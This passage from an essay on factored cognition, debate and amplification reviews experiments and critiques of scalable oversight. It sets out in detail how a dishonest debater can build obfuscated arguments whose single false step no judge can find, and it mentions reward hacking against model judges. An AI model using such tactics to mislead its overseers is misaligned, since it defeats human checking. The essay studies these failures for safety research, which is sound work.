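steps. At 81% per step, practically no true claim would ever pass. Just to keep the recall at 0.42, judges would have to approve 99.4% of sound steps, and for a recall of 0.90 they would have to approve 99.93%. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, and factored evaluation depends on their getting easier faster than they multiply. The results at depths 1 and 2 don't reveal whether they do.

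A rule that tolerated a few failed steps would avoid much of this, but it would also accept any false argument with only one bad step, which is the kind a clever opponent would write.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

While Ought was running these studies, a team at OpenAI was testing debate, a related proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments from the second half of 2019 in which people played all the parts. The questions came from a book of tricky physics problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form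 debates, even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably find the right answer.

The dishonest debater at first gained an advantage by being evasive, so the team made the debaters narrow their dispute, round by round, to one small claim. But a small claim taken out of context is often ambiguous. "The displacement of the iceberg" can include the air inside the iceberg or leave it out, and with only 250 characters for an argument, the dishonest debater could adopt whichever meaning suited the current round. The team therefore let a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, who doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack. People can only imitate this, for instance by keeping a teammate out of the room, whereas a developer can save a copy of a model. In this respect experiments with people understate what models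 could do, as the tools-and-budgets reading implies.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which none of these rules solved. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody, including the debater, can locate even after dividing the argument into parts.

Logic provides a recipe. Suppose the debater has to defend a false claim $F$. The debater picks some statement $A$ that seems about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

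$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

Together they prove $F$, so they can't both be true. If $A$ is true, the second is false. If $A$ is false, the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one of the two is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends $A$ by picking another such statement, $B$, and asserting

$$B \Rightarrow A \qquad \text{and} \qquad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A.$$

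Both of these are true if $A$ is true, and exactly one is true if $A$ is false. The debater treats $A \Rightarrow F$ the same way with a third statement, which makes four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. The honest debater may be certain that $F$ is false but have no particular claim to object to. A judge who checks one claim at random has about one chance in a thousand of finding the flaw.

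An example with prime numbers shows why intelligence may not help. Quick tests can show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. To name a range that does contain one, the honest debater would have to make progress on factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that look like it. They were more worried by the physics debates. As far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, and the honest arguments looked much the same. They laid out two honest arguments for comparison, which had already reached about 20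 and 30 claims with large parts still to be added. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one of the smallest claims, and they thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. With 60 such claims, even 99% confidence in each leaves only a 55% chance that all of them are true.

The same trick defeats Most Interesting Branch, because the honest expert doesn't know which branch to pick. It also applies to amplification, where, according to a comment under the post, the equivalent is a decomposition containing questions that the model doesn't know how to answer. Nobody can always tell such a decomposition from a good one without working through all of it.

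### A reply that works for robust arguments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that hiding a flaw no longer gives an advantage. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues from that subclaim, and a person checks the last one. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither system knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover's ignorance of the flaw, which protected it under the earlier rules, now prevents it from identifying an estimate to challenge.

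Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can, on average, keep a lying prover from profiting. The required effort grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. The proof shows only that a good strategy for the estimator exists, and training would have to find it. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

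An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small errors. In the corrected definition, an argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. If a claim needs all of $q$ subclaims to hold, $\rho$ is $q$. Ought's rule that every step must pass works this second way, so it is where a single error is easiest to hide, which hardly matters in an argument with four steps but does matter in one with 152.

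Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, worked out how much stability helps. In their version, one side splits the claim into subclaims and loses at once if the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities based on the argument's structure. If the claim is false, the opponent has at least a one in $\rho$ chance of picking a false subclaim. If the argument has $d$ levels, about $\rho^d$ repetitions will probably expose a false conclusion. For five levels of 99 studies each, with two thirds in favour every time, that is about a thousand repetitions, compared with about 9.5 billion claims in the full tree. The guarantee holds for every question, whereas the one from Brown-Cohen and colleagues holds only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it can use human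 judgement only by asking people questions and receiving their answers.

This reply stops obfuscated arguments from winning by rejecting every fragile argument, including the true ones. It suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence and would still hold if a few of them were wrong. Barnes and Christiano had asked how to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones when an error in any one of many claims can undermine the whole, as in their physics arguments. That question is still open unless somebody finds a less fragile way to make the same case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check proofs of the mathematical parts and keeping debate for the rest.

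There is little evidence yet about whether systems can learn to play this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained very small language models, with about a billion parameters, as prover and estimator. The models settled into uninformative or exploitative play, which Guan and Hou attribute to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn. Models of that size reason so poorly that the result is weak evidence about stronger ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested a different form of debate, in which two models argued about mathematics in front of a model judge. This training reduced the tendency to learn wrong answers that the judge rates highly.

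Obfuscated arguments fit neither reading of the human results well. Every step in the logical recipe is explicit, and the problem would remain even if each judge assessed their own step perfectly, so intuition getting lost between short steps can't explain it. Tacit skill still matters, because an expert who has worked through hundreds of physics problems may rightly distrust an argument whose setup feels messy, yet have no way to convey this to a judge. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts can justifiably be 90% sure of far more things than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

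Better tools and more money help only up to a point. A group that can check every claim cannot be misled by a hidden flaw. But in the logical recipe, each extra round doubles the number of claims to check and takes the dishonest debater only a little ingenuity per claim. Cheaper copies therefore let the group check larger arguments in full, but the debater can still make one too large to check. Ought's film-review study could not have run into this problem, because its trees had about four steps and judges looked at every one.

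## Comparisons from crowd work and forecasting

Researchers in two older fields, crowd work and forecasting, have compared people doing a whole task with people doing it in pieces. Ought's early studies did not make this comparison. In crowd work, online platforms give small jobs, called microtasks, to people who usually never meet. In forecasting, a common piece of advice is to estimate a difficult number by estimating its parts.

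### The same task, whole and in pieces

In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) gave each of 110 people one of three simple clerical jobs to do both whole and in pieces. Forty-two people added up a ten-item receipt, 28 sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained, and 40 transcribed about 30 seconds of an audiobook. In the version split into pieces, they added one item at a time to a running total, compared two lines at a time, or typed out the recording in five short parts.

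Adding and sorting took longer when the tasks were divided into pieces. Cheng and colleagues report that adding up the receipt took about 42 seconds longer, though their statistical model puts the difference at 19 seconds, on top of 55 seconds for the undivided task. Dividing this task therefore multiplied the time by between 1.3 and 1.8. Transcription took about as long either way, perhaps because people who had the whole recording were already pausing it and working in parts.

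People also made fewer mistakes when the task was split into pieces. In the model, the chance of getting the receipt wrong fell from about 10% to about 5%, a benefit that measuring only hours would not show. One possible reason for the improvement is that people wrote down intermediate results they would otherwise have had to keep in their heads.

But each person did all their own pieces, so nobody had to catch up on a stranger's work. In the catching-up model, $r$ was close to zero, and most of the extra time probably went on typing and clicking. The researchers also supplied a complete procedure, which for sorting was the standard algorithm quicksort, so participants only had to make the comparisons. The study therefore shows that people can do better with a good explicit procedure than by improvising, but it gives no evidence about tasks where nobody has such a procedure.

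### Programming in turns of a few minutes

*A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming* (Aghayi and LaToza, 2022) describes a study much closer to Relay. The researchers compared two crowds of seven with 14 developers who each worked alone. Everybody had 205 minutes to program part of an online shop, and the researchers used hidden tests to check for 39 required behaviours. The lone developers could see all the existing code, about 2,000 lines. A crowd member saw one function with its description, and had up to 15 minutes to pick a missing behaviour, write a test for it and program it. Other members reviewed the contributions and rejected about 40%.

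The crowds got an average of 29.5 behaviours working, while the lone developers got 5.3. That is 4.2 per crowd member, so division required about 25% more labour. A panel that didn't know who had written which code found no significant difference in quality. Ought's participants, in contrast, needed at least 12 times as long when they divided SAT questions. Crowd members worked on about 32 microtasks each in 117 minutes, or less than four minutes per microtask. Relay's turns lasted ten minutes, so longer steps don't explain the difference from Relay either. Very short steps can therefore require little extra labour, at least for this kind of programming.

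The crowds seem to have lost time mostly in combining their work. When submitted, crowd members' code added 2.3 working behaviours per person per hour, compared with 1.6 for the lone developers, though the difference was not significant. Measured at the end of the session, the crowds' figure was 1.2, and 54% of the code they had submitted was still there. Other members had edited or deleted the rest. Better coordination might have saved some of that work, as the tools-and-budgets reading would predict.

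The comparison favours the crowds in some ways. The lone developers worked over a remote connection to the researchers' laptop and took an average of 164 minutes to finish their first task, much of it spent learning unfamiliar code. In a longer project they would have spread that learning time over more work, and the 25% would probably have grown. There were also only two crowds, so one unusually good team could have shifted the average a lot.

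A bigger problem is that Aghayi and LaToza prepared the division themselves and did not count the time it took. They wrote each function's description and specified its inputs and outputs. In an industrial project they had studied earlier, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks preparing such material for a crowd of six, who then worked for four weeks. That is four person-weeks of preparation for 24 of programming, although some of the preparation was design work that any project needs.

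Someone who understood the whole shop had already decided where to divide it, so the crowd members started with the kind of well-specified subtasks that Relay's players had to invent. The study does not show whether people who each see only one function could have worked out what the functions should be.

### When the work changes under way

An expert can divide up a task in advance only if they can foresee the work involved. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues argue in *Flash Organizations* that microtask workflows suit only goals simple and modular enough to plan entirely beforehand. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who worked on both that study and *Break It Down*, said in Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software* that open-ended goals "cannot be broken down into thousands of independent parts".

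Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, examined what goes wrong when workers follow a fixed sequence of steps. According to a reader's summary, 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), workers could not switch to a better plan even when they had found one, and they tended to think about their own step instead of the final product. According to further notes on 1Cademy, an early design decision could prove incompatible with later steps, and when one worker dropped out, everyone further down the sequence had to wait. Teams organised by role adapted more easily because their members could talk while they worked. But without a fixed sequence, these teams planned inconsistently, did things in a poor order and left out essential steps, according to 1Cademy's *Workflows Encode the Best Practices* (2021).

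Amplification need not use a fixed workflow. A person in HCH chooses the subquestions after reading the question, and can ask different ones once the answers come back. Copies of a model also don't drop out. The harder problem is getting a warning to the person who can act on it. A worker who discovers that a question rests on a mistake can only say so in the answer, and the worker above has to recognise how it affects the plan. If the mistake was made three levels up and each worker passes on the warning 80% of the time, it arrives only about half the time.

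Members of the role-based teams could change the plan, but they also remembered the project from one hour to the next. Amplification can provide that freedom but not the memory. If the freedom mattered, the failures of fixed workflows come from poor tools, but if the memory mattered, they are closer to what the tacit-skill reading predicts. Comparing a lasting team with short-lived workers who can rewrite the plan would help to separate the two explanations.

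Members of lasting teams also get to know each other, and Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016) showed in a field experiment that this familiarity is valuable in crowd teams. Short-lived workers have no time for that, although copies of one model might not need it, since each could guess how another would read a note.

### Estimating a number through its parts

Research on numerical estimates shows more precisely when dividing a question helps. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid film used in the United States in a year. They concluded that estimating the parts and multiplying them usually improves accuracy and is unlikely to reduce it.

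MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, qualified this conclusion. They reanalysed the 1975 results together with a later study, and found that dividing the problem had helped on all nine problems with very large, unfamiliar answers but made no overall difference on the other six. In a new experiment with 280 people and ten quantities, some people estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated parts that the researchers had chosen. The error is the factor by which an estimate was too high or too low, so a perfect estimate scores 1, and estimates of 50 and 200 both score 2 if the true value is 100.

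| Quantity (in the US unless stated) | True value | Error when estimated whole | Error when estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
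| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat produced worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Dividing the problem improved estimates for five of the six large numbers and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement on the large numbers as almost 20-fold, but they calculated this by subtracting one error from the other. Taking the ratio of the errors instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold. For shoes and trousers, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

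Errors in the parts of an estimate can cancel or compound. Suppose 160 million drivers have an average of 0.15 accidents a year each, which makes 24 million accidents. Someone who guesses 80 million drivers and 0.3 accidents per driver also gets 24 million, because the errors cancel. If they instead guess 0.075 accidents per driver, they get 6 million, a quarter of the true number.

More generally, suppose an estimate is the product of $k$ parts, each typically wrong by a factor of $f$. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about

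$$f^{\sqrt{k}},$$

because some of them cancel. If they all go in the same direction, it is wrong by $f^k$. For three parts that are each wrong by a factor of 2, these come to about 3.3 and 8.

Division therefore helps much more when the direct guess is very inaccurate than when it is already good. People who guessed the number of car accidents directly were typically wrong by a factor of 93. With three independent parts, each part could be wrong by a factor of nearly 14 before the combined estimate was equally inaccurate. Direct guesses of the number of presidents were wrong by a factor of only 1.23, so each of three parts would have to be within about 13% of the truth to match that accuracy.

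The parts also have to be easier to estimate than the whole. In the question about Argentine immigrants they weren't, since people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. One part required the population of the United States, and the median estimate of that population was wrong by a factor of about two.

MacGregor and Armstrong suggest testing whether to divide a question about a large, uncertain quantity by first asking several people to estimate both the whole and the parts. They advise against dividing the question if people agree better about the whole. Amplification could do this easily by asking several copies of a model, as a kind of ensembling. But copies may agree because they share a mistake, and then their agreement is not a sign of accuracy. Shared habits, such as guessing too low whenever a number is large, would also push the errors in the same direction, so that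 they compound instead of cancelling.

Even when dividing a question removed the largest errors, it seldom produced an accurate answer. Over all ten quantities, people who estimated the parts came within 10% of the truth 9.0% of the time, compared with 10.9% for people who guessed directly. They had expected to succeed 32.6% of the time. A worker in a larger tree who relied on that confidence would trust the estimates far too much.

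### What transfers to amplification

None of these experiments isolated people as strictly as Mosaic did. The people adding up receipts each did every piece themselves, and the people estimating car accidents knew what the parts were for. The crowd programmers read a summary of the project and could ask each other questions. Short steps added little overhead in the programming study, where workers had some idea of the whole, but the overhead may be considerably higher when they don't.

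The experts who designed the divisions are harder to replace. In amplification, each worker has to divide the question they receive, usually without having seen the questions above it. Supporters of the tools-and-budgets reading can hope that workers will learn to do this from good examples, much as programmers learn to divide a program into functions. On the tacit-skill reading, the experiments look successful because the designer supplied the skill that can't be divided, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to divide the designer's work. To test this, an experimenter could repeat the programming study with crowd members who also write the function descriptions, each seeing only a small part of the design. The same issue arises when language models do the steps, since the people who build such systems can reuse crowd-work designs. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing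 Workflows* (2023) catalogues these designs from 107 papers.

The divisions were also only one or two levels deep. This matters little for labour costs, because people carry out only one level per round and a 25% overhead per round would be easily affordable. But errors can build up from round to round, because each new model learns from answers that contain the previous model's mistakes.

If a quantity is the product of three parts, each of those is the product of three more, and so on for five levels, the answer depends on 243 numbers at the bottom. If each number is typically wrong by 10% and the errors are independent, the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.4. If all 243 are 10% too high, the answer is more than ten billion times too high. Few real questions require multiplying so many numbers, and adding them would be much safer, since a sum of positive numbers that are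 each 10% too high is only 10% too high. How far errors spread in a deep tree depends on how the workers combine the answers as well as on how accurate the answers are. In these experiments, the researchers had nearly always chosen the method of combination also.

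## The argument that intuition and tacit skill cannot be divided

On the tacit-skill reading, divided work will keep needing somebody who understands the whole task, as the researchers did in the programming study. The argument behind this reading has five steps:

1. Experts at hard tasks rely partly on knowledge that they cannot state.
2. A short-lived worker has only the skills they arrived with, the text they receive, and whatever they can work out before their time runs out.
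3. So if nobody can state a piece of knowledge, and acquiring it takes longer than one step, no worker in the group ever has it unless they brought it with them.
4. Without it, the group can match the expert only by following rules that do the same job, although none of the workers understands why they work.
5. Workers who don't understand the rules can't tell what the rules will lead to, so the workers' good intentions don't make the result trustworthy.

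If intuition and tacit skill cannot be divided, amplification on hard tasks either performs worse than a skilled person or loses the trustworthiness it was meant to provide. Defenders of amplification have questioned nearly every part of this argument. They reply that experts might be able to state far more than they do, and that workers already have a good deal of intuition they can use within a single step. Christiano also thinks a group can be safe even if nobody in it sees the whole task.

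### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but can't say how. Polanyi knew that the police could get some of this knowledge from witnesses by asking them to choose from a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. This method let witnesses communicate more of what they knew, but some of it stayed tacit, because they still couldn't say how they matched a remembered nose to a pictured one.

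Polanyi's earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) uses a different kind of example, riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into a curve on that side. For a given angle of lean, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going half as fast must turn four times as sharply. Polanyi could state this rule exactly, but it is useless to a beginner, who can't calculate and steer at the same time.

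Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, separates three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). They threaten amplification to different degrees.

| Kind | Example | Why words don't pass it on | Threat to amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | A laboratory's unwritten tricks for getting a device to work | People keep it secret, don't realise that others lack it, or would need too long to write it down | Small if workers learn to write good notes, larger if the notes would be enormous |
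| Somatic | Balancing on a bicycle | A body or brain has to practise | None for skills the workers already have, serious for skills they would have to develop during the task |
| Collective | Knowing when a remark is rude | People absorb it by living among others who share it | None for copies of an adult who belongs to that society, serious for the shared judgement of a new field |

Collins regards collective knowledge as the hardest kind to make explicit. Yet much of it causes no difficulty for amplification, because every copy of a person already has it. In ten minutes, a worker can still tell that a letter sounds insulting, and a radiologist can still read an X-ray. So it matters more whether the workers had the knowledge before their step began than whether anyone can state it.

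The argument depends on tasks that require skills nobody has yet, which the group must develop along the way. These are also the tasks that iterated amplification is ultimately for. Showing that experts have tacit knowledge isn't enough, because trainers could hire the experts.

### What happened when people tried to write expertise down

Collins began with the TEA laser, which works with gas at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. Collins interviewed the scientists involved for *The TEA Set* (1974). None of those he interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in personal contact with somebody who already had one.

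The articles weren't enough even for physicists with months to spare, which looks like strong support for the first step of the argument. But Collins later identified one thing the articles had left out, which was that certain electrical leads had to be short. Some builders had copied a layout with short leads without realising that the length mattered. Once somebody realised it, the knowledge could be stated in a sentence. Workers in an amplification tree can also ask follow-up questions when something doesn't work, which readers can't do with a journal article.

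Other knowledge took much longer to pass on. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins describes a measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. Physicists in Moscow made this measurement about 20 years before anybody in the West could repeat it. He suggested that scientists report how much time and practice a measurement took, so that others would know how long to keep trying before concluding it was wrong. Workers in a tree could easily do the same. This wouldn't give the worker above the skill, but it would help that worker judge what a failed attempt means.

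The sexing of day-old chicks was long a standard example of a skill that only years of practice could teach. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and are right more than 98% of the time. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed a man who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years. They turned what they learned into brief instructions on where to find a small structure and how to judge its shape, which is rounded in males and flat or hollow in females. People with no experience got about 60% of 18 photographs right, little better than guessing. With the instructions, they got 84% right. Experienced sexers scored about 72% on the same photographs.

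Seeing the difference, the part of the skill that seemed most mysterious, turned out to fit on a page that anybody could read in a ten-minute step. But the beginners didn't become better than professionals. The gap between 72% and 84% is about two of the 18 photographs, and difficult cases were more common in the photographs than in a hatchery. A professional also has less than four seconds to pick up a live chick, expose the right spot and decide.

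But the rule came from a man with 50 years of experience and from psychologists who study how people recognise shapes, not from the beginners. The programming study had the same limitation.

Intuition may also be worth less than it seems. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared how well experts and formulas combined information about a person to predict health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The experts' level of experience made no consistent difference.

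A rule usually weighs up a case as a whole at least as well as an expert does, even though this seems like the hardest part of the expert's work to hand over. Some of the inputs to such rules, such as a rating of how anxious a patient seems, are still someone's impressions. That fits amplification well, because one worker can form an impression in a short step and another can combine the ratings.

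Formulas do fail when something unusual happens. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who started this line of research, imagined a formula that correctly predicts a professor's weekly visits to the cinema. Somebody who knows the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. In a group that divides up its reasoning, the worker who hears about the leg may not know anybody is predicting the cinema visits.

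These studies suggest that people who call knowledge tacit may mean that nobody has stated it, that stating it would take too long, or that nobody could state it in a form others can use. The laser's leads and the chicks' anatomy are examples of the first kind, where better questions and more practice would help, as the tools-and-budgets reading predicts. A storekeeper who knows where 20,000 items are is an example of the second. Writing a catalogue at a minute per item would take 333 hours, which may be too long for a person but trivial for copies of a model. Cycling is the clearest example of the third kind, because the rule exists but the learner can't use it. Only the third kind fully supports the first step of the argument.

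However, the evidence is biased in favour of amplification. Researchers could check whether a laser worked, whether a chick grew into a hen or a cock, and whether a patient relapsed, so they could test a rule and discard it if it failed. They can't check rules this way on the tasks amplification is meant for, such as planning a transit system. Researchers are also more likely to publish a rule that works than a failed attempt to find one.

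### One-day workers and Hessian-free optimization

In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky tried to name a task on which amplification would get stuck. He imagined copies of a clever worker who each exist for a single day. Each copy starts the day knowing arithmetic but little other mathematics, and can understand algebra by the end of it. He asked how any number of these copies would invent Hessian-free optimization.

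This is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training looks at the slope of the network's error, meaning how the error changes as each weight changes. The Hessian is a table of how those slopes themselves change, with one entry for every pair of weights. It is useful for choosing the next step but far too big to write out, since a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization never builds the table $H$. It needs only the table's effect along one direction $v$ at a time, which it can get by comparing two slopes:

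$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(w + \epsilon v) - \nabla L(w)}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $L$ is the error, $\nabla L$ its slope, $w$ the list of weights and $\epsilon$ a small number.

One-day workers given the two slopes could carry out this formula, because it requires only subtraction and division. To invent it, someone has to see that knowing the curvature would help, that the whole table is impractical to compute, and that the table's effect along one direction is enough. Yudkowsky picked the example because he knew of no everyday comparison that could replace real understanding. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any such picture could explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Even if one existed, people who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

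Yudkowsky accepted that the workers might succeed by following rules that amount to running an intelligent computer program. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's imaginary room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following instructions. If those answers include a dinner order, the person doesn't control what is ordered. Similarly, kind and honest workers couldn't ensure that the group used Hessian-free optimization for good ends, because they wouldn't understand what it was or how the group was using it.

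Christiano replied that he had never assumed that a system made of trustworthy parts must itself be trustworthy. In his view, a system goes wrong when some process inside it searches hard for results that nobody wanted. He hoped to start with weak helpers that contain no such process, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without creating one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could create such a process by accident, and that amplification would fail if creating one was the only way to make the system more capable.

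Christiano thought that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions humanity faces. The obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. Christiano thought it possible to do things that seemed to him harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization, but he didn't propose testing that example, since developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He hoped instead that he and Yudkowsky could find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed. Ought's experiments over the next two years did not settle the matter, because answering SAT questions and judging film reviews did not require anyone to form a new and difficult concept.

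The challenge looks much less hopeless if the workers already know calculus, and such people are easy to find. But Yudkowsky could then pick an idea that takes those people more than a day to learn. He and Christiano therefore disagree about whether important problems require ideas that even the best available workers couldn't learn in a day. Yudkowsky conceded that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do well. His objection depends on the one-day limit, which exists because training needs so many recordings.

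Another critic of HCH explains why the limit might matter so much. People usually work on a hard problem by asking a question, learning from the answer, and using it to ask a better question, rather than by dividing the problem once and solving the parts. Suppose each answer increases a person's understanding by 10%. After $t$ questions it has grown by a factor of $1.1^t$, about 7 for 20 questions and about 190 million for 200. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a worker with time for only 20 questions could fall far behind, even if other people answer all 20 perfectly.

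A worker could also ask a helper what to ask next. The critic doubts that this would work, because finding the right question is often about as hard as solving the problem, and the helper lacks the understanding that the first worker has built up. Christiano's preferred version of HCH lets a worker return to the same helper several times and refer one helper to another. That would preserve some context, but it wouldn't give anyone more time to work. The critic estimated an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show that people new to a subject, working for 30 minutes each, could together solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook. Such an experiment would test the tacit-skill reading much better than SAT questions did.

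### Design work that needs one mind

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI alignment, bases his objection on years of inventing devices in teams. On a single project he might sketch the algorithms, estimate how much signal would reach the detector, read the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and work out what the users needed. He wasn't the best person at each of these jobs, and wasn't even very good at some. He did them all because the best solution to a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappears when somebody realises that the users never needed what the team had assumed. These solutions are hard to notice unless one person has all the information in their head.

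Byrnes agrees that ten people can design a better device than one. In his experience, they do this by constantly explaining things to each other until each of them understands most of the project. He expects that the project would collapse if they were replaced with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time, because nobody would understand their own part well enough to do it. He also thinks that workers who know only a narrow task will get stuck, and that showing them the whole project would not make the safety argument work, because a worker who knows the overall goal and acts to advance it is no longer doing the kind of divided work that was supposed to be safe.

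Much of what Byrnes describes is explicit. The specifications of the laser and the chip are in writing, so a group could ask, for every pair of parts, whether changing one would solve a problem with the other. Five areas of work make 10 pairs. A device with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, which is a lot for a team of engineers but perhaps not for copies of a model. But the worker who gets the laser and the algorithm needs to know enough about both to recognise an unexpected solution. The objection is therefore mainly about how much a worker can read and understand in one step, and it would be much weaker if each step were long enough for a worker to take in the whole project.

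Byrnes's second explanation is closer to tacit skill. He suggests that a person's understanding consists of a vast number of habits that stay inactive until the person encounters something they recognise. A programmer can work with the rough rule that a program runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac, because another habit will interrupt if a file path appears. In divided work, Byrnes says, the expert gives a report and leaves, so they aren't there when something comes up that they would have recognised.

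A group could imitate these interruptions by keeping a list of lessons and checking every step against every lesson. With 1,000 lessons and 1,000 steps, that is a million checks, which at a minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Cheap copies of an AI model would make this affordable, but only for lessons that somebody has written down, and an experienced colleague is valuable partly because they remember things that nobody thought to record.

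Byrnes doubts most that divided work could produce a new concept. For example, nobody had the concept of information entropy, a measure of how much information a message carries, before Claude Shannon's 1948 paper. Byrnes thinks inventing concepts requires trying many lines of thought and learning from experience which kinds tend to succeed. A person who has done this for years has a sense of which lines to try that a new worker lacks. A record of past attempts might replace some of this sense, though reading the record could take up a whole step, as it sometimes did in Relay.

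### Whether HCH could match Ramanujan

Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician of the early twentieth century, was known for reaching results through sudden flashes of insight. A LessWrong user asked in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* whether people reasoning in explicit written steps could reproduce the intuitions behind those results. One system epistemically dominates another, roughly, if it knows everything relevant that the other knows. Christiano wants HCH to do this because a model that knows more than its supervisors could mislead them. The user accepted that explicit steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them. The user was less sure that explicit steps are enough to find such results, since no later mathematician has reasoned the way he did.

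The post opens with a puzzle that a friend gave Ramanujan. On a street with houses numbered 1 to $n$, the numbers to the left of house $x$ add up to the same total as those to its right. If $n$ is between 50 and 500, what are $n$ and $x$? Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that gives the answer for every such street. He said he had known at once that the answer must be a continued fraction.

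Somebody can write the reasoning out in short steps. The two sums are equal when

$$x^2 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Setting $m = 2n+1$ and $y = 2x$ turns this into

$$m^2 - 2y^2 = 1,$$

which is a case of Pell's equation. Mathematicians have long known that its solutions come from the continued fraction for $\sqrt{2}$. The first few pairs $(m, y)$ are (3, 2), (17, 12), (99, 70) and (577, 408), and the last of these gives a street of 288 houses with $x = 204$. Anybody who remembers school algebra can check each line, but the checker would probably not have thought of making the substitution.

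A group without that idea could still solve the puzzle. There are only 451 possible values of $n$, so 451 workers could try one each and find 288. If they also tried shorter streets, they would get 1, 8 and 49, and somebody might notice that each number is six times the previous one, minus the one before that, plus 2. That pattern gives all the longer streets too. Search can replace insight when there are few possibilities and each is easy to check, but Ramanujan had no such short list of candidates for his infinite series for $1/\pi$.

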